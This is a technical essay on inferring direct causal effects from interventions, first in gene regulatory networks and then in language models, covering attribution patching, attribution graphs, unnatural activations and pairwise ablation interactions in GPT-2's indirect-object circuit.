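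The preprint applies inspre to 788 genes in K562 cells, a line of human cancer cells. Of the 620,156 ordered pairs of genes, 131,155 (21%) had a significant total effect, but the fitted graph has 10,423 arrows, or 1.7% of those possible. Brown and colleagues calculated how much of each significant total effect travels along the shortest path between the two genes. In the running example, the shortest path from A to C is the direct arrow, which carries 0.3 of the total effect of 0.7, or 43%. Among the K562 genes, the median was 11%. For 4,183 pairs the figure was above 100%, because other paths partly cancel the shortest one. Tracing a single path between two genes would therefore give a poor idea of how one affects the other.

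These figures depend on the fitted graph, and nobody knows the true one. For the real data, Brown and colleagues added a constraint that approximately rules out loops, because this improved convergence. Fitting the K562 network therefore didn't use inspre's ability to handle feedback.

The assumption of few arrows has some independent support. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* examined 5,247 perturbations in the same cell line and found that only 41% of those targeting a gene's primary transcript significantly affected any other gene.

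### Probabilities for individual arrows

Inspre returns one graph without indicating which arrows are doubtful. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (Han, Vo and Brown, 2025) introduces a method, IBCD, that gives each possible arrow a probability of being real. IBCD treats the matrix of measured total effects as the data and models how probable that matrix would be under each possible set of direct effects. It assumes beforehand that most direct effects are close to zero.

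IBCD also models how measurement errors are related when two effects share an intervention or a target gene. In simulations with 50 variables, replacing this error model with a cruder approximation cut the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real arrows found, from 0.88 to 0.43. With the full error model, IBCD recovered simulated graphs of up to 500 variables more accurately than inspre and the other methods, except when there were only five samples per intervention. Its probabilities were not overconfident and may have been too cautious.

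Han and colleagues then fitted IBCD to 521 genes in two separate K562 screens. With a version of IBCD that expects a few genes to have many connections, the probabilities from the two screens had a correlation of 0.57. This is evidence that the arrows are reproducible, although an error caused by nonlinearity could appear in both screens. Han and colleagues consider linearity perhaps their most limiting assumption.

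### Pruning indirect links

A simpler approach starts with an arrow for every total effect, then deletes each arrow whose effect could come through a longer path. The graph-theoretic version, transitive reduction, keeps as few arrows as possible while preserving which variables can reach which others.

Knowing only which effects are present is not enough for this. In the running example, the same effects are present with or without the arrow from A to C. Transitive reduction returns A → B → C in both cases, so it deletes the arrow from A to C even when that arrow is real. With feedback, transitive reduction may not even have a unique answer. If three genes all affect one another, a loop in either direction preserves every effect.

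Some biologists also use the sizes of the effects. They delete the arrow from s to t if every link on some longer path has a stronger correlation than s and t have with each other. Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas (2021) show in *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* that this can fail too. In their counterexample, s affects t directly with strength −0.1 and also through two other variables, with every link on those routes at −0.2. The overall correlation is

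0.04 + 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.02

The rule deletes the direct arrow because 0.02 is smaller than 0.2, even though the arrow is stronger than either indirect route. Inverting the matrix avoids this mistake because it subtracts the indirect effects instead of comparing the links in the indirect routes with the total effect.

Waldorp and colleagues instead recommend invariant causal prediction, which searches for sets of causes that predict a variable equally well in every experiment. It has to consider every subset of the possible causes, so the computation grows exponentially with their number.

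### Predicting double perturbations

If effects are additive, single perturbations should predict double ones. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, using an experiment that activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells. Their additive baseline predicts the activity of every other gene as

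(value with A activated) + (value with B activated) − (value with neither)

They compared the baseline with seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of cell data. The models also learned from half of the double perturbations, while the baseline used none. On the other half, every model had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

The values are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the underlying effects. If activating A doubles a gene's activity and activating B triples it, the baseline predicts six times the original activity, while adding the raw changes would predict four times. Whether two genes count as interacting therefore depends partly on the scale. The same choice of scale arises in a language model, where effects may add up in the next-token scores but not in the probabilities.

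Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 significant interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. This low rate may make the network look more additive than it is, because many genes barely respond to either perturbation, so the additive prediction is trivially right for them. Deviations within the range expected from noise also don't count as interactions. When two perturbations shifted a gene in the same direction and interacted, their combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

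Beating the deep-learning models isn't strong evidence of additivity either. *Systema*, another benchmark, includes a baseline that averages the two single-perturbation profiles, so it predicts only half the change that the additive baseline does. Simple baselines of this kind also performed about as well as established models. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the comparison between simple baselines and pretrained models as unsettled because the pretrained models do better on some newer measures.

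In *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (October 2026), Lorch, Zhang and colleagues model gene activity as a noisy process that settles into a new equilibrium after each perturbation. On two sets of double perturbations, this nonlinear model predicted the full range of responses across cells better than a purely additive baseline. On one of them, an additive baseline with a learned nonlinear correction did about as well. The additive methods also came closer to the model at predicting only average activity, so part of the model's advantage lies in predicting how cells differ.

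Lorch and colleagues also extract direct effects from their model. In a linear system that starts at zero, a perturbation gives an initial push v, and the genes settle at a state ℓ where their regulation A balances the push, so that Aℓ + v = 0. With one independent perturbation per gene, this gives

A = −VL⁻¹

where the columns of V and L are the pushes and the final states. It is again an inversion of total effects. For a nonlinear model, a generalized form of the formula gives the linear system that best reproduces its responses.

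### From cells to neural networks

Two of the biologists' problems, interventions of uncertain strength and noisy readings, largely disappear in a neural network. In the example with C = B², a researcher could use a change of 0.001, which would shrink the false direct effect to 0.00025. But the result would hold only for small changes. It would predict that ablating A lowers C by 1, when C actually falls by 0.75.

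A known layer order also removes one cause of heavy tails. It fixes the determinant of the matrix of total effects at 1, so the inversion never divides by a number close to zero. Inversion still amplifies errors, and some errors remain even with exact readings, because researchers usually average effects over a limited sample of inputs.

Averaging alone can create a false arrow. Suppose that on half of the inputs A raises B by 1 and B raises C by 1, and on the other half neither has any effect. A never affects C directly. But all three average total effects are 0.5, and inverting them gives a direct effect of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a neural network, the researcher can invert the effects for each input separately and then average, which gives the correct answer, zero. Biologists can't do this with Perturb-seq, because sequencing destroys the cell, so they never see the same cell with and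 without the perturbation.

A penalty on the number of arrows could also help with features, particularly rare ones that are active on only a few of the sampled inputs, but it is appropriate only if few features directly affect one another. Sparse autoencoders don't guarantee this. Few features are active at each token, but those features could all be connected, because the residual stream carries each layer's output to every later layer. The penalty would then delete real arrows. Lorch and colleagues use a different penalty, which shrinks direct effects without setting them to zero. They warn against taking a small entry as evidence that one gene doesn't regulate another.

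## How close trained networks come to being linear and Gaussian

Only the argument for observing variables in pairs needs Gaussian data. Inverting total effects and predicting joint interventions require linearity, but the noise can have any distribution. Nonlinearity therefore affects what a researcher can learn from both recording a network and intervening on it, while non-Gaussian data limits only what they can learn from recording.

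### Why wide random networks are Gaussian

In a newly initialised network, a unit receives a weighted sum of the n units in the layer below:

g = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1/n. If the values h are fixed, g is exactly Gaussian, with variance equal to the average of the squared values. In deeper layers, h depends on earlier random weights, so g is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. As n grows, the average of the squares approaches a fixed number and the mixture approaches a single Gaussian. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, prove that the remaining error is at most of order 1/√width. An extension of their result covers attention layers.

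But the randomness in this theorem comes from the weights. It describes many randomly drawn networks that are all given the same inputs. A causal graph describes one network with fixed weights, and the graph's variables vary because the inputs do. If there were only two possible inputs, every unit would take at most two values, however wide the network. Training also makes the weights depend on one another.

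### Activations in trained networks

*Expected Attention* (2025) reports that in trained language models, the vectors entering the attention and MLP layers look roughly Gaussian apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. Values inside those layers look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports outliers of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with activations of at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions can account for more than half of the variance there, so a few outliers largely determine the covariances.

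Kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, in standard deviations. It is 3 for a Gaussian. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) calculated it over the 1,280 coordinates of the residual stream at each token of a 200-million-parameter model, and found values far above 3. Randomly rotating the same vectors brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails seem to come from training. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis rises sharply during training, but less so with a smaller learning rate.

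The result after rotation is weak evidence that the network's features are Gaussian. Each rotated coordinate is a sum of many small contributions, and such sums tend to look Gaussian even when the contributions do not. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point and expect many features to be sparse.

Activations look more Gaussian when the text is restricted to one concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined the neurons of a Llama model separately for each concept, and found an average skewness near 0 and an average kurtosis near 3, which are the values for a Gaussian. Skewness measures lopsidedness, and opposite skews in different neurons could cancel in the average. Pooling several concepts can make a neuron's distribution non-Gaussian. For example, if a neuron averages 0 on one concept and 4 on another, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, the combined distribution has two peaks.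 Even if each neuron is Gaussian, the neurons may not be jointly Gaussian.

### Covariances of sparse features

Sparse autoencoder features are much further from Gaussian. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses an autoencoder that keeps the 20 largest of 65,536 coefficients at each token and sets the rest to zero, so the average feature is active at one token in about 3,300. A binary feature active at that rate would have a kurtosis of about 3,300.

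Rare features that are never negative also have lopsided correlations. Suppose two on-off features are each active at a fraction p of tokens. Their correlation is 1 if they are always active together, but only −p/(1 − p) if they never are, which is about −0.01 when p is 1%. A feature that completely suppresses another therefore barely changes their covariance. Counting how often the two coincide would hardly reveal the suppression either, because most pairs of rare features never coincide in a million tokens anyway.

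The inverse covariance matrix can also show links that don't exist. Let F measure how strongly a text is French, with the value 0 at 98% of tokens, 1 at 1% and 2 at 1%. Whenever F is active, two later features G and H each switch on with probability 0.9. G and H do not affect each other and are independent given F, yet their partial correlation given F is 0.47, slightly more than the 0.45 for the real arrow from B to C in the running example. Partial correlation removes only the part of G and H that is linear in F, but their real dependence on F is a step, so the zeros in the inverse no longer match the conditional independences.

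If a feature stays at exactly zero while its causes vary, its noise term cannot be independent of those causes, because it has to cancel their effects exactly. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features, such as the top 20, also adds an artefact, because a feature that grows can push another out of that set even if neither affects the other in the model.

### Linear and nonlinear parts of a transformer

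The residual stream is linear, since every component's output is simply added to it. The other parts are linear only under certain conditions.

An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens of vectors that depend linearly on the residual stream. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head is linear. But the weights come from a softmax of scores, and each score is a product of two quantities that the head computes from the residual stream. If a head attends to only two tokens and their scores are equal, each gets 50% of the attention. Raising one score by 2 increases that token's share to 88%, and raising it by another 2 adds only 10 points.

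Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. If a researcher adds a feature that is perpendicular to the existing vector and equally long, the total length grows by a factor of √2, so normalisation shrinks everything that was already there by 29%. A large feature can therefore weaken every other feature without any specific connection to them.

Researchers can bypass the nonlinear activation functions of an MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the layer's output from its input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserted transcoders and sparse autoencoders into GPT-2 Small. This made computation strictly linear along the paths through the MLP layers and through the vectors that attention heads carry, but the attention weights remained nonlinear.

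### Attribution patching

Attribution patching tests how far linearity holds, using little compute. It estimates the effects of patching every component from one backward pass, whereas exact activation patching takes a separate run for each. The estimate for each activation is the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, multiplied by the change the patch would make. These estimates would be exact if the output depended linearly on each activation.

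In the earlier example with C = B², the derivative at B = 1 is 2. Attribution patching predicts that ablating B lowers C by 2, but C actually falls by 1. In general, for an activation that changes by δ,

exact effect = (first derivative) × δ + ½ (second derivative) × δ² + remainder

Here the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, which accounts for the whole error.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects. They also tried a correction that splits the patch into five steps and adds the second-order term at each step.

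| Task | Combinations | Error of attribution patching | Error after five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient in a sentence about two people | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 4 | 7–44% | 7–23% (three combinations) |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The tasks are not strictly comparable. The second prompt swapped one name for another in the first task but replaced a word with a random token in the other two, which may have moved the activations further.

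The correction did little to reduce the error on factual recall. With enough small steps, it should approach the exact effect for any smooth network, so either the output changes very abruptly along the path or curvature is not the only source of error. A single large step can also increase the error, as it did on the recipient task in Pythia-410M, from 22% to 47%.

Most of the curvature arises downstream of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. A researcher therefore can't judge whether an effect is linear by inspecting the patched component.

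Attribution patching is better at producing a shortlist than at measuring effects. On the recipient task in GPT-2, it found 19 of the 20 most important attention heads. But it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked that head 27th instead of 7th.

Estimates can be much better for single neurons, whose patches are smaller. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied MLP layers in Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. On subject–verb agreement, exactly measuring the 32 neurons with the largest estimates reduced the total error to 1% of the total effect. Factual recall required 5,664 exact measurements to reach the same accuracy.

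Accuracy also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in two models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5.

When inferring a graph, the sign of the errors matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues found that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Averaging over more prompts does not remove such errors. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Measurements that were all a fifth too small produced a false arrow in the chain A → B → C, and inverting a matrix of attribution-patching estimates could produce false arrows in the same way.

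Recurring errors are also predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured some effects exactly on a few prompts and used the average error to correct estimates on others. This cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual recall. But on the recipient task in one model, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the measured cases were unrepresentative.

### Attribution graphs

A researcher can build a linear substitute for a nonlinear network on one prompt, instead of approximating the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this in three steps.

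1. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to all later ones.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation.
3. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

The input to each feature t is then a sum over earlier nodes s:

input to t = Σ (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

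Each term is an arrow in the attribution graph. These weights are direct effects, so the same matrix inverse as before, T = (I − B)⁻¹, gives the total influence of one node on another. This reverses the calculation for gene networks, because here the researcher reads off the direct effects and calculates the totals.

The features themselves still have thresholds. Suppose a feature has an input of 1.2 and a threshold of 1, and an earlier feature supplies 0.5 of the input. The linear calculation predicts that ablating the earlier feature lowers the later one from 1.2 to 0.7. But 0.7 is below the threshold, so the later feature drops to 0. The matrix inverse gives the right answer only for changes that leave every feature on the same side of its threshold.

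Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to a particular token. In one example, the model completes the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" with its acronym, yet the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. Freezing normalisation likewise hides how a large feature shrinks all the others.

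Later methods restore some of this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds them to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals that make a head attend to a token, using a single forward pass and no substitute model.

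An attribution graph reproduces the model's output on its prompt exactly, but only because error nodes add back whatever the features miss. Without the error nodes and the freezing, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model matched the model's next token on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graphs by changing features in the original model. They describe the results as generally agreeing with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. This supports using a graph to choose experiments, but it does not show that the graph predicts the size of each effect.

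### Large changes and unnatural activations

Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, but interventions are often large. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply a feature by as much as 15.

A network may not respond to small changes but respond sharply to bigger ones. Grant and colleagues describe a hypothetical direction where later layers respond only to the sign of the value along it. Lowering the value from 3 to 0.5 doesn't change the output, but lowering it to −0.1 does. The derivative at 3 is zero, so attribution patching would miss the effect, as would a researcher who makes small changes to keep the response linear.

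Large changes can also produce activations that no input would, even if every individual value is normal. Suppose the natural values of two features fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found unnatural activations in experiments with three common methods, including rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder.

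An unnatural activation would be harmless in a linear network, where the same weights apply everywhere, but in a nonlinear network it may switch on units that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and has one hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. They try to turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the classes. This succeeds for one of the B inputs, but only because it activates the normally inactive unit, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

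Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases in language models. They first planted hidden pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts in four models, so that they would know which interventions relied on them. Measuring how far the edited activation was from its natural neighbours did not identify those interventions. On a task about gendered pronouns, successful edits that used a planted pathway tended to be *closer* to natural activations than other successful edits. It worked much better to restrict later neurons to their normal range of activity and check whether the effect disappeared, unless the pathway used only an unusual combination of individually normal values.

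They then applied this test to the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on subject–verb agreement. That intervention used a direction found by a search that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary patching. The low figures for the other models are encouraging, although the test could have missed unusual combinations in those models too.

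### Linear on one input and linear across inputs

A smooth network is approximately linear near any single input. The causal model x = Bx + e is a stronger assumption, because it uses the same matrix B for every input. Attribution graphs are approximately linear only near a single input, since a different prompt changes the attention weights and therefore the direct effects between the same features.

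Averaging over prompts produces a single matrix, but it may describe none of them. In the earlier example, where the effects were present on only half of the inputs, averaging created a false arrow. It can also hide real ones. Suppose that on half of the prompts A raises B by 1 and B raises C by 1, while on the other half A lowers B by 1 and B lowers C by 1. A never affects C directly. On every prompt, raising A by 1 raises C by 1, because two negative effects multiply to a positive one. The average total effects are 0 from A to B, 0 from B to C and 1 from A to C. Inverting them gives a direct effect of

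1 − 0 × 0 = 1

from A to C. The averaged graph therefore omits both real arrows and contains one that does not exist. Inverting prompt by prompt, which was enough in the earlier example, is not enough here, because averaging the arrows afterwards would cancel them. The researcher has to keep the two groups of prompts apart or report how much the effects vary.

Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that patching results averaged over prompts support a claim about the average effect on those prompts, but not about what a change would have done on a particular one. In a network, a researcher can find that out by running the change on that prompt. The restriction still applies to changes nobody has run, including joint interventions whose effects are predicted from pairwise results.

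## Experiments that disable two components together

Researchers have compared single and double ablations most thoroughly on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and mostly on one task, indirect object identification.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right. Researchers usually measure the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

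Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used causal interventions to trace the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads (three groups) | 9 | 0–6 | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| S-Inhibition heads | 4 | 7–8 | steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | 9–10 | copy "Mary" to the output |
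| Negative name movers | 2 | 10–11 | push the output away from "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 9–11 | contribute after a researcher ablates the name movers |

Ablating all three name mover heads does surprisingly little damage, because other heads make up for most of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Ablating one head at a time gives little sign of these backup heads. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the name movers as a group and examining what the remaining heads contributed. Most later studies have dropped such group ablations and rank components by single patches. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that relying on single patches systematically misses causes that are each sufficient alone.

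### One head and the rest of the network

Vaidyanathan and colleagues first compared the effects of noising and denoising each head. The difference between the two effects is the head's interaction with everything that bypasses it. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' orderings of a model's heads, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
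|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | the two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object identification | different names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification | different names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
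| Completing a range of years | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement depends heavily on how much the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one, as the curvature bound predicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also gradually moved the activations of six heads from their clean values to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

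Individual heads can look important by one method and irrelevant by the other. Restoring the clean output of the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting that output in a clean run (noising) lowers it by only 0.29. The induction head L5H5 has the opposite pattern, with a denoising effect of 0.02 and a noising effect of 1.08.

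Much of the result for L5H5 probably comes from the corrupted prompts. They contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring a signal that "John" occurred twice still leaves the later heads with no "Mary" to copy. Interactions almost disappear with corrupted prompts that only swap the two names. But ranking heads by the effect of noising them on those prompts would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, so prompts that make effects look additive can also hide parts of the circuit.

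Trained models also differ from the artificial ones researchers use to test their methods. Tracr, for example, compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers already know the correct circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so patching one variable usually doesn't affect the operations that read the others. A method that assumes additive effects could therefore succeed on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

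### Serial overlap between heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then ablated heads in pairs, combining each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the nine heads before it in the circuit, for 36 pairs. On 1,000 prompts, they replaced each ablated head's output with its output on a matching prompt that had different names. The interaction was negative for all 36 pairs, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, so ablating both heads did less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone.

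They attribute this to a serial dependency, in which the S-Inhibition heads use information from the earlier heads. A linear network would also produce negative interactions here, because the effects of heads in series overlap. Each interaction would equal minus the part of the early head's effect that passes through the S-Inhibition head. If an early head's whole effect passed through the four S-Inhibition heads, with each route passing through only one of them, its four interactions would add up to minus its own effect.

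The published numbers come close to this.

| Early head | Group | Fall in logit difference when ablated alone | Sum of its four interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | induction | 1.08 | −1.01 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| L4H11 | previous-token | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| L6H9 | induction | 0.44 | −0.52 |
| L5H9 | induction | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| L0H1 | duplicate-token | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| L0H10 | duplicate-token | 0.17 | −0.18 |
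| L5H8 | induction | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| L2H2 | previous-token | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The sum is within 20% of the head's own effect for all nine heads except L5H8. A sum can exceed the effect if some routes pass through S-Inhibition heads in both layer 7 and layer 8, because each of those routes is counted twice. It can also exceed the effect if the head also lowers the logit difference by some other route.

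Serial overlap could therefore explain nearly all of these negative interactions, but the match does not prove that it does. If the network multiplied the signals from an early head and an S-Inhibition head, as an AND gate does, the sums could look the same. One more run per pair would help to separate the explanations:

1. Ablate the early head and save the output that the S-Inhibition head then produces.
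2. Run the intact network again, with only the S-Inhibition head set to that saved output.
3. Compare the fall in the logit difference with the interaction.

If the two heads contribute additively, the fall equals the negative of the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report only effects on the output, so both explanations remain possible.

Mueller gives an example of what researchers can gain by measuring an internal variable. In a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a feature that promotes the next number had no incoming arrows, because the method had kept only features with a measurable effect on the output. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the quantity to explain. The new graph contained earlier features for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

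### Positive interactions from the same cause

The S-Inhibition heads also feed the two negative name movers, and all eight interactions between the two groups are positive, from 0.11 to 0.63. The negative name mover L10H7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate the S-Inhibition head L8H6.

A linear network would also produce this pattern, so a positive interaction doesn't prove that two components can replace each other. The route from an S-Inhibition head through a negative name mover pushes the output away from "Mary". Disabling either component removes this harmful route, so adding the two separate effects counts the benefit of removing it twice. The sum therefore underestimates the damage from disabling both, which makes the interaction positive.

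Pairs of heads in the same layer avoid the ambiguity, because neither head receives the other's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report interactions for two such pairs, +0.040 between L9H9 and the backup L9H7, and −0.014 between L9H9 and the backup L9H0. Both values differ reliably from zero, so the network is not exactly additive. Both are much smaller in magnitude than the −0.503 between L5H5 and L8H6, but two pairs are too few to establish how large same-layer interactions usually are.

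On the task of completing a range of years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small in pairs, replacing each layer's output with its average over the corrupted prompts.

| Pair | Interaction |
|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 |

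Earlier work described these layers as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A simple chain would make the interactions negative, and four of the six are. Ablating MLP1 alone lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP1 and MLP2 have overlapping functions, so each matters more when the other is missing. A linear network could give the same result if MLP2 partly cancelled what MLP1 adds, because ablating MLP1 alone would then remove both its contribution and the cancellation.

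### Why ablating every head does less damage

The largest interaction in the study is between the 26 heads in the circuit and the other 118. Ablating the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone also lowers it more on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts.

Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Ablating them when the circuit is already ablated raises it by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the outside heads help the model when the circuit is present and push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is absent.

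Even a linear network can produce this kind of reversal. Suppose that routes through both groups raise the logit difference by 2.52, and that routes through the outside heads alone lower it by 1.08. If the circuit is intact, ablating the outside heads lowers the logit difference by 2.52 − 1.08 = 1.44. If the circuit has already been ablated, the shared routes are gone, so ablating the outside heads removes only the routes that lower the logit difference and raises it by 1.08. The reversal does show that a group of heads has no single fixed effect, but the same is true of variables in a linear system that lie on each other's paths.

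This result complicates a common way of evaluating circuits, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains. The fall of 1.44 combines the loss of the outside heads' own contributions with the loss of whatever passes between them and the circuit.

### Finding backups with double ablations

Gong and colleagues ablated heads in the same circuit by setting their outputs to zero. On their prompts, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

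| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects of random sets of the same size were roughly additive. Effects were also nearly additive within each of the two groups, so almost all the excess came from the interaction between the groups, which was 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

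Gong and colleagues then calculated each head's direct contribution to the logit difference. The three name movers together contribute 2.52. Removing them raises the contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39. The documented backups therefore supply only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 switches from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27 when they ablate the name movers. This change of 1.52 is larger than the change in any of the eight backups.

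To confirm that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Their method for finding backup heads, conditional co-ablation, ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are ablated. They scored several methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

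| Method | What the researcher does | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | ablates each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a refined form of attribution patching | takes derivatives in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removal | ablates each head with the name movers gone | 0.758 |
| Correlation | records how each head's output size varies with that of the name movers | 0.93 |
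| Conditional co-ablation | ablates each head with and without the name movers | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution | ablates the name movers and reads every other head | 0.971 |

The result depends mostly on comparing each head's effect before and after the removal. Many heads that matter afterward also mattered before, and subtracting the earlier effect excludes them. The result also depends on removing the name movers in particular. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

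Pairwise interactions were nearly enough for this purpose. Removing one name mover, so that each test ablates only two heads, gave an AUC of 0.94. With all three name movers as the primary set, a score that adds up only the pairwise interactions reached 0.927. AUC depends on the order of the scores and not their values, so these results are little evidence that pairwise interactions can predict the size of a joint effect.

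Two methods that take less computation did about as well. Correlating output sizes requires no intervention, but it benefits from all eight backups being in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues compared only heads in those layers, its AUC dropped to 0.776, against 0.909 for conditional co-ablation. Reading the heads after ablating the name movers scored higher in the same comparison, at 0.887. It needs only one intervention, but it has an advantage because it closely resembles the procedure that produced the backup labels.

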